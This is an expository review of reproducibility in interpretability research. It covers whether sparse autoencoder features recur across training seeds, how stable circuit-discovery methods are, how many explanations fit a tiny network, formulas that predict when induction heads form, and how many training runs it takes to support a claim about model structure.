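Both a₁ and a₂ are most similar to b₁. The one-to-one assignment pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for a total similarity of 1.65, because the other pairing totals only 1.00.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this assignment twice, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both assignments gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold is demanding, since the best match among 32,768 random directions in a 768-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15.

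The first two SAEs each had 32,768 latents and were trained on the output of one feedforward block in Pythia-160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. They shared 42 per cent of their latents. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30 per cent. Both the model and the SAEs were larger in that comparison, so it doesn't show which lowered the overlap.

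The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in an SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

A latent that doesn't recur in a second dictionary can still look meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation for each latent and scored how well the explanation predicted which texts activate it. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent, which had a similarity of only 0.10 to its assigned partner in the second dictionary, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1.

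The type of SAE also matters. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared, but they used ReLU and smaller dictionaries. ReLU doesn't guarantee stability, however. Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained ReLU SAEs on small networks that solve equations from physics, and only 1 to 2 per cent of the directions had a cosine above 0.7 across SAE seeds. About 77 to 141 of the 512 latents were active at once, to describe an activation vector with 128 entries. So many active latents place little constraint on the dictionary, which may explain the low overlap. Patil and colleagues still argue that the causal effects of their features are stable across retrained networks. They give a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table they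 cite lists values between 0.11 and 0.33.

Using the same seed for every SAE can hide the problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. An earlier study used these SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, so its success probably depended partly on the shared seed.

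### Larger dictionaries share a smaller proportion

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured the overlap at three dictionary sizes on one model, Google's gemini-embedding-2, which turns each text into a single vector. They trained two SAEs with different seeds at each size:

| Latents | Active per text | Matched across seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
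| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The matched share falls as the dictionary grows, but the number of matched directions rises from 470 to 17,856. A larger dictionary therefore yields a greater number of reproducible features, along with many more that another seed doesn't recover. The fall in the last row may not be due to size alone, because the number of active latents also doubled, and Paulo and Belrose found that increasing it lowers overlap. Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions, so their percentages come from a somewhat looser test than those for Pythia and Llama.

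Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activation space, not as a list of the features a model really uses. Peng and colleagues propose that such a list does exist and that SAEs recover its most common features first. In their account, a dictionary too small for the whole list fills its remaining latents with mixtures of features. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, for instance, they found a single latent that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films.

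If this is right, the common features in a small dictionary should also appear in all larger ones. About 73 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. In the larger dictionaries, features that were active more often were more likely to persist. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation, mostly gave no matches and never more than 15 per cent.

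These results support the idea of a stable core, but they don't show that the remaining directions would also become consistent across seeds in a large enough dictionary. One could test this by training dictionaries of 131,072 latents from several seeds and checking whether directions that match have replaced those that failed to match at 32,768.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

With two dictionaries, a feature either has a match or it doesn't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. For each feature i in one SAE, they counted the number Xᵢ of the other 95 that contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

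p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

The average was about 0.75. Features counted as stable if p̂ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52 per cent were stable, 10 per cent were unstable and 38 per cent were in between.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by switching off randomly chosen features and measuring the damage. Unstable features are active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four unstable features for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference. The unstable features still contributed far less to the reconstruction. When the researchers put the damaged reconstructions back into GPT-2, switching off unstable features also harmed its next-token predictions much less than switching off stable ones.

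Stable and unstable features also differed in content. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time for unstable features and 11 per cent of the time for stable ones. Explanations of stable features more often described phrases and broader groups of meanings.

The region of activation space that unstable features occupy does recur, so these features aren't simply noise. Two dictionaries can describe the same region equally well without sharing any directions. For example, one SAE might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240° in a plane, while another learns 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct every point in the plane by adding positive amounts of two neighbouring directions. But the closest directions from the two sets are 60° apart (a cosine similarity of 0.5), so none of them match.

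Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in similar subspaces. The unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 59 to 65 per cent of the full space, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable subspace in one SAE accounted for nearly as much of the variation among unstable features in another SAE as they did in their own. This is weaker evidence than it would be for a small subspace, because even a random subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions would capture about 60 per cent of the variation.

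An artificial dataset of 100 known features in 32 dimensions shows that the mechanism can produce instability. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 were confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

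They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the features were stable across seeds, but their automatic explanations could still score highly. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned, and it is useful to also check whether the feature reappears across seeds.

### Remedies and what they cost

Training an SAE for longer helps only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Changing the type of SAE has a larger effect, but usually makes the reconstruction worse:

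| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active latents, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. With about the same number of active latents, the ReLU version leaves 16.7 per cent of the variance unexplained and TopK leaves 10.8 per cent. JumpReLU reconstructs almost as well as TopK, with about a third as many unstable features.

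Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from several runs. They pooled the directions, removed near duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and trained the result briefly. The combined dictionary was more stable than an ordinary SAE, as expected, since they selected its directions for stability. The more informative result is that it explained almost as much variance. The method requires training several SAEs, and further training made some of the selected features less stable again.

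A proposal that needs less computation is to penalise the squared size of the SAE's weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tests this with TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among latents that remained in use, the share found with all three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But about 90 per cent of the latents fell out of use. With 40 active latents per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained, and 35 per cent of these is about 600. Two per cent of the full dictionary would be about 330, so the number of reproducible features grew far less than their share did.

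Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check. Their baseline is also much lower than the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose measured on a larger Pythia model with a similarly strict criterion, so the penalty may partly correct a weakness of their set-up.

The surviving features were more useful for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. With the penalty, the success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent, but this counts only features with a valid explanation. The number of sampled features with one fell from all 300 to 185 of 300.

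### Circuits that depend on the examples

Automated circuit discovery requires a set of examples but no trained dictionary. The researcher collects inputs that show a behaviour, such as sentences where a model must work out which of two people receives a drink. An algorithm then scores every component or connection by its contribution to that behaviour and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. A different set of equally suitable examples can change the scores and therefore the circuit.

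Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this variance in 2025 by treating a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Méloux's team found that circuits from EAP-IG, a method that scores the connections in a transformer, changed markedly even when the prompts were only paraphrased. The model and the behaviour stayed the same, so the difference came from the procedure.

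Anani and colleagues propose a way to keep only the parts of a circuit that don't depend on a few particular examples:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p.
2. Run any circuit-discovery algorithm on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often the algorithm selects each component.
4. Include a component if it is selected with a probability above a threshold τ, exclude it if the probability of leaving it out is above τ, and otherwise abstain, which also keeps it out of the final circuit.

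The guarantee follows from the random deletions. If someone changes r examples, there is a probability of pʳ that the deletions remove all of them, in which case the algorithm sees the same data as before. The change can therefore alter a component's selection probability by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ will stay above one half as long as

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½

which gives

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

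With the settings for image networks (p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95), the right-hand side is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single added, removed or replaced example. Larger datasets allow more deletions, and Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes. The 1,000 repetitions take only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary run because they reuse most of the calculations.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit will remain unchanged, but the formula supports only a slightly weaker claim. Suppose the algorithm selects a component 95.1 per cent of the time, including every time one particular example is present, which is 40 per cent of the time. Without that example, the selection probability is (0.951 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 91.8 per cent. The component would still win a majority vote, but it would fall below the 95 per cent threshold, so a new certification would leave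 it out.

The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. In GPT-2 small, they performed three language tasks perfectly with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections. Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits from different random seeds were similar, and that circuits for the same object overlapped more when the researchers rediscovered the circuits on unusual images.

The accuracy figures for image networks are harder to interpret. The researchers switched off the rest of the network and tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would get a perfect score. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94 per cent accurate, while the full network was only 7 per cent accurate. The circuits may have isolated useful evidence for each class, but they don't reproduce what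 the full network does with these images.

The guarantee covers small edits to one dataset, but not a retrained model or a different discovery algorithm. Paraphrasing every prompt replaces the whole dataset, which is usually far more than r changes, so the guarantee doesn't cover the main problem that Méloux and colleagues found. It also doesn't rule out another circuit that explains the same behaviour equally well, because an algorithm could consistently return the same one of two equivalent circuits.

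### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In large models, nobody can list every possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore used networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates give this result, for example

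(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

When both inputs are 1, a OR b in the first formula is 1, while both bracketed terms in the second are 0. Explaining the network requires identifying which gates it uses and where they are.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate. To see why this can have several answers, suppose a neuron has these activations:

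| Inputs a, b | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

If activations above 0.4 count as 1, the neuron computes a OR b. With a cut-off of 0.85, it copies a, and with a cut-off of 1.35, it computes a AND b. Its interpretation must also be consistent with those of the neurons before and after it, but an average of 536 interpretations per circuit still met this requirement, 45,543 in total.

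They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They applied the causal test to each candidate set of neurons, pasting in values from other inputs. For just two algorithms, 159 sets passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of possible locations for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, probably because it left less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

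These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places in a network as two incompatible explanations, and many of the circuits overlap. If a network has two duplicate neurons, for example, a circuit might work with either of them or with both, and few researchers would call these rival explanations. The 45,543 interpretations also passed only a consistency check, not the stricter causal test. But two different algorithms passed the causal test for one network, and duplicates can't explain that disagreement.

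### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues point to a dispute about a method that searches for directions in which a model stores the variables of an algorithm. Critics showed that changing the activations along such a direction could switch on pathways that are normally inactive, so the explanation might misrepresent how the model works. The method's defenders answered that they could still use it to predict and control the model's behaviour. Similarly, physicists describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which give identical predictions.

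Others may prefer to tighten the criteria until one explanation remains. In the XOR experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to include a causal reason for leaving out any component. They also suggest combining several kinds of evidence, but they don't demonstrate that any of these proposals would leave only one explanation. Sun and Toneva compare interpretations through the sets of networks that implement them, which avoids the need for a single explanation.

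For features, unlike circuits, there is a proof that suitable conditions can restore uniqueness. Peng and colleagues assume that a model's representation of every input x is exactly

f(x) = A z(x)

where A contains M directions and z(x) activates at most K of them. They also assume that the inputs cover every combination of K features in enough variety, and that every set of 2K directions is clearly independent. Under these conditions, any other dictionary that reproduces f exactly and is equally sparse must have at least M directions, and if it has exactly M, it is the same dictionary in a different order. A smaller one would need at least 2K active directions for some inputs.

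If trees always appeared beside pavements, a single word for "tree beside a pavement" would be efficient. But describing a tree on its own would take that word and another meaning "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better once the inputs are varied enough.

The independence condition helps reconcile this theorem with the unstable features in GPT-2. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the theorem doesn't apply to the 20 features that Gerasimov and colleagues confined to a plane. SAEs failed to recover those same features consistently. Features with directions of their own could therefore be unique even though features crowded into a few dimensions are not. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, whereas the main SAEs on GPT-2 left about 11 per cent of the variance unexplained. Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for approximate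 dictionaries, but it guarantees recovery of only the most common features.

How much uniqueness matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to steer a model can use any direction that has the intended effect, even if training with another seed would not produce it. But Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features, which might allow them to verify that it will never lie. A single dictionary is not complete enough for this, because one trained with another seed may contain a deception feature that the first lacks.

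## Predicting internal structure from the training set-up

Most of what researchers know about internal structure comes from training a network and then examining it. For a few structures, they can predict part of the result from the training settings. In modular addition, the theory of how frequencies compete can predict which frequency a neuron will learn, but its proof covers only a simplified network. For language models, the most developed prediction is about induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern.

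### When induction heads form

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested how the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence) affect when induction heads form. They trained GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million weights, each on a billion tokens of web text, and also included six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

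To detect an induction head, they gave a model the same 50 random tokens twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention that each token in the second copy gives to the token that followed it in the first. During training, the best head's score stays low, rises abruptly and then levels off. Aoyama and colleagues fitted three straight lines to this curve and took the point where the first line meets the second as the onset. Across 35 models, the number of updates before the onset was roughly

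U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before the onset by about 23 per cent, and doubling the context size cuts it by about 35 per cent. The model still trains on more text before the onset, because each update contains twice as many tokens. Model size made no detectable difference.

To check the formula, they trained models with six combinations of batch and context size, using three seeds for each. The averages below convert what appear to be base-10 logarithms in the paper:

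| Batch size | Context size | Onset from the formula (updates) | Average onset over three seeds (updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula's predictions differ from these averages by 2 to 37 per cent, while the standard deviation between seeds was only about 2 to 16 per cent, so the seed seems to matter less than whatever the formula leaves out. But the spread is poorly estimated from three runs, and if onsets are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be half the estimate or six times as large. The checkpoints were also far apart in some runs. With a batch size of 128, the average onset came after about 127 million tokens, between checkpoints at 100 and 200 million, so its exact position depends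 on the fitted lines.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed onset, which overstates the formula's accuracy. They measured both in tokens, and the number of tokens is U · B · C, so B and C appear on both sides of the comparison. Even a rule that put every onset at the same update would correlate strongly with the observations. Their test on held-out models is a better guide, and there the formula explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of U.

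The forecast also depends on what counts as the onset of induction, because a head can start to improve long before it works well. For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), which uses a different measure, reports that induction appears in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model at about 6 billion tokens.

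All the GPT-2 runs used the same peak learning rate, so the formula can't show how the learning rate affects the timing.

### Whether they form at all

The formula doesn't include the amount of repetition in the text. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens, more repetition made the score rise more steeply but had no significant effect on the onset. They tested so few settings that they could have missed a moderate effect.

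Repetition affects whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues describe it with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "the cat sat while the cat slept", "the" and "cat" recur, so the frequency is 2/7. Only "the" is followed by the same token both times, so the reliability is 1/2.

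They trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two, and fitted a boundary above which induction heads form:

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, the reliability has to reach about 37 per cent at a frequency of 10 per cent, and about 89 per cent at a frequency of 1 per cent. The total number of repeated pairs isn't enough to predict whether they form. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 10 per cent and a reliability of 30 per cent, but not at a frequency of 30 per cent and a reliability of 10 per cent, although 3 per cent of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

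Longer contexts can also delay the onset. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that in a simplified transformer, the time to in-context learning grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict between their results and a study of a recall task. In ordinary text, a longer context supplies more tokens and more repeated pairs per update, but it also adds distractors. They suggest that the extra tokens and pairs outweigh the distractors in language modelling, while the recall task mainly measures the effect of the distractors.

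The abrupt rise doesn't seem to require special examples when it happens. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples influenced the formation of induction heads and found that these samples were spread evenly over training. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples in the window where the rise occurred. This fits a formula based on the total number of updates.

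Signals from early in training may give a more precise forecast. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, used attention to the previous token to predict when induction would appear. After fitting the constants on five Pythia models, Dong predicted the onset in six other models with a median error of 5 per cent, while induction was still at its baseline. Other definitions of the onset gave errors of 4.4 to 13 per cent, and signals from random heads gave an error of 42.5 per cent. This is one author's result on six models, so it needs independent replication.

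### Which parts of a finding carry over

None of these forecasts identifies the head that will do the work. Trott's five kinds of correspondence between circuits help to separate the parts of a finding that should hold for another model from those that may not. Induction heads are a good example:

| Respect | What would carry over | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A component does the same job | Researchers have found them in models of many sizes |
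| Timing | It forms at a similar point in training | Depends on batch and context size |
| Position | It sits in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | Relative depth tends to be similar |
| Relations | It works with the same kinds of component | It needs a previous-token head, by definition |
| Configuration | Its weights or activations have a similar geometry | Trott cites none |

The heads responsible for a behavior can change within one training run even while the behavior persists. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* found this for induction in all three models it examined. In OLMoE, an open language model, the two strongest heads when induction formed had selectivity scores of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training.

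Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. The onset formula shows that this definition is too narrow for claims about timing. Previous-token heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in every Pythia size, but these models were all trained with the same batch size and context size. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs with a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, induction heads, which depend on previous-token heads, began to form after only about 53 million tokens.

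### Studying training or the finished model

Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI should be able to do three increasingly difficult things:

1. Predict a property of a model from its training set-up, ideally before the run begins.
2. Intervene when a run is heading towards an unwanted result.
3. Design a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property.

Partly trained checkpoints of a model were better predictors of what it would finally memorise than smaller, fully trained models were. Angelica Chen and colleagues changed the point in training at which a language model developed internal syntactic structure, and confirmed that this structure led to a later improvement in grammar. Designing training to produce a chosen result is less advanced than either predicting results or testing their causes. Nobody knows what share of women the training pictures for each profession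 should contain if an image generator is to match official employment statistics, and copying the target share doesn't work.

Biderman and colleagues add that these abilities suggest understanding but don't prove it, since one can predict a property by fitting a curve. The onset formula is such a fit, and its exponents don't come from a theory. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to describe mostly coarse statistics. They compare it to physics and interpretability to biology, which suggests that researchers would still need to examine individual circuits directly to learn many of their details.

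The strongest case for studying finished models is that a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how that particular model behaves. Even if 94 per cent of runs develop some structure, the model could be among the other 6 per cent, and the way to find out is to examine it directly. Researchers can also repeat tests on finished weights cheaply, while few can afford to train a large model twice. Trott considers a related objection, that automated tools could soon map the circuits of every new model from scratch. He replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how these models resemble and differ from one another.

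Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining a finished model's outputs is useful for product assurance and compliance, and that fixes after training are often necessary. But studying a finished model can mislead researchers about why a structure exists. Neurons that respond to a single class of image once seemed a promising basis for interpretation, but later work found that they harmed performance and were left over from early training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that disabling an induction head in a final model shows only that the model depends on it at that checkpoint. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had to intervene on the formation of these heads to test whether it had caused in-context learning to develop.

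When deciding whether to release a model, a developer should give more weight to examining it directly than to predictions from its training set-up, because no theory of training yet predicts a large model's circuits in enough detail to replace direct examination. To keep a fault found in that model out of the next one, the developer also has to know what in the training caused it.

### Choosing data to select an algorithm

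Singular learning theory offers one way to connect data to structure. It is a statistical theory of models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights around a solution. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

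When the network that outputs pu + qv is trained only on examples where u = v, the loss depends only on p + q. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a strip along the line p + q = 1, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Adding examples in which u and v differ would also determine p − q. The strip would become an ellipse with an area proportional to ε, and λ would rise to 1. Changing the data can therefore change the coefficient λ of a solution that remains perfectly accurate.

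The coefficient matters because, when two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian statistics favours the one with the lower λ. With n training examples, the odds in favour of solution A over solution B are roughly n^(λ_B − λ_A). If λ_A is lower by 1 and there are 10,000 examples, the odds are about 10,000 to 1.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use this idea to choose training data that favour a particular structure. Let h contain the weights given to different training examples, and let μ contain measurements of the network's structure, such as learning coefficients. For small changes,

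dμ = χ dh

The entries of χ, called susceptibilities, show how strongly each measurement responds to each change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Structural Inference* and used them to separate induction heads from other heads in a transformer with 3 million weights. Wang and Murfet start with the change in structure they want and use the pseudo-inverse of χ (the closest substitute for an inverse) to find the smallest change in the data that should produce it.

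Wang and Murfet tested this on transformers that classify strings of brackets. The transformers could learn a nesting rule, which accepts a string if every bracket closes properly, as in "(())()". They could also learn a counting rule, which only checks that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it also accepts "))((". Wang and Murfet left strings like "))((" out of training, so both rules fit the training data perfectly. They used these strings as the out-of-distribution test, on which the nesting rule scores 1 and the counting rule scores 0.

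Using susceptibilities from 30 trained networks, they looked for examples that would affect the two solutions differently. One type, "almost nested", is a correct string followed by two extra closing brackets. Another, "almost equal", has two extra brackets of one kind and mostly has more closing than opening brackets up to any given point. Both rules reject both types, so the new examples don't reveal which rule is right. For each data mix, Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks, combining ten seeds with ten data orders:

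| Training data | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The first change worked as intended. It raised the learning coefficient of networks that used the nesting rule and left the others nearly unchanged, and all 100 new networks learned to count. The second change, which was meant to raise the coefficient of the counting solutions, lowered the coefficients of both kinds of solution, but more for the nesting solutions. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for an equation that holds only for small changes.

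Another experiment varied the training weight of tokens that complete repeated patterns in a small language model, with four seeds per setting. Ignoring these tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while counting them four times made the heads form sooner. Models with the ordinary weighting typically had one induction head, and those with the fourfold weighting often had three.

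These experiments come closer to designing a network's internal structure than the onset formula does, but the bracket experiment required networks that had already learned each rule. The method therefore can't yet select a structure that nobody has seen. It also assumes that gradient descent favours the same solutions as Bayesian statistics, an assumption that Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis.

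In larger models, the link between this geometry and particular circuits is less clear. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tracked all 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks of a Pythia model through 154 checkpoints. They measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to changes in each component's weights, and how much the predictions changed when they removed the component's output. Changes in the two measures had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, which limits the sensitivity measure's use for locating a new circuit. Two other geometric measures were more specific to individual components.

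### What several seeds can establish

Suppose that a structure appears in every one of n runs. Let p be the share of all possible runs of the same recipe that would develop it. The probability of finding it n times out of n is pⁿ. A one-sided 95 per cent lower bound rules out every value of p that would make this result less than 5 per cent likely. The bound is therefore the value at which pⁿ = 0.05, or

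p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all with the structure | Lower bound on its frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 94% |

If all n training runs show a structure, the one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound on how often it appears is close to 1 − 3/n for large n. Showing at this confidence level that the structure appears in at least 95 per cent of runs requires 59 runs that all have it, and showing that it appears in at least 99 per cent requires 299. With ten runs, a single exception lowers the bound from 74 to 61 per cent.

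The calculation assumes that the runs are independent draws from one training recipe, that the test for the structure makes no errors, and that researchers report every run. Wang and Murfet's 100 networks aren't quite independent, because each seed and each data order occurs in ten of them. Fine-tuning runs that start from one pre-trained model can be independent, but the bound then applies only to fine-tuning that model.

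Researchers must also choose the structure and the threshold before they look at the runs. Suppose they check 20 unrelated structures, each of which appears in half of all runs. Each structure has a 1/32 chance of appearing in all five runs, but the chance that at least one does is about 47 per cent. If they report only that structure, the bound of 55 per cent is wrong.

A bound of 5 per cent for a single run means that the run alone can't rule out that the structure is rare, not that the structure probably is rare. A theory of why the structure forms, or results from similar models, can justify more confidence than the count alone.

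### What to report

Another team can test an interpretability finding only if it knows what to repeat and what would count as a failure. A report should specify:

- the architecture, the data mix and its order, the seed, the batch and context size, the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer, the weight decay and the checkpoint
- whether the claim concerns function, timing, position, relations or configuration, and to which models it should apply
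- the prompts, the score, the threshold and the level expected by chance
- what replaced a component's output when the researchers switched it off, since zeros and averages can give different results
- the type, size and seeds of any sparse autoencoder, or the examples used to find a circuit
- how many runs the researchers trained, what varied between them, and how many failed or lacked the structure
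- a result that would count against the claim, preferably on a new seed or on out-of-distribution inputs

The claim "head 7 in layer 5 is an induction head" describes one set of weights. A claim that others could test on new runs would be "with this recipe, at least one head reaches a prefix-matching score of 0.5 by step 5,000, as it did in nine of nine runs". Nine successes give a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound of 72 per cent on the share of runs that produce such a head. If a tenth run had no such head, the bound would fall to 61 per cent, and the team that trained it would have a specific exception to explain.
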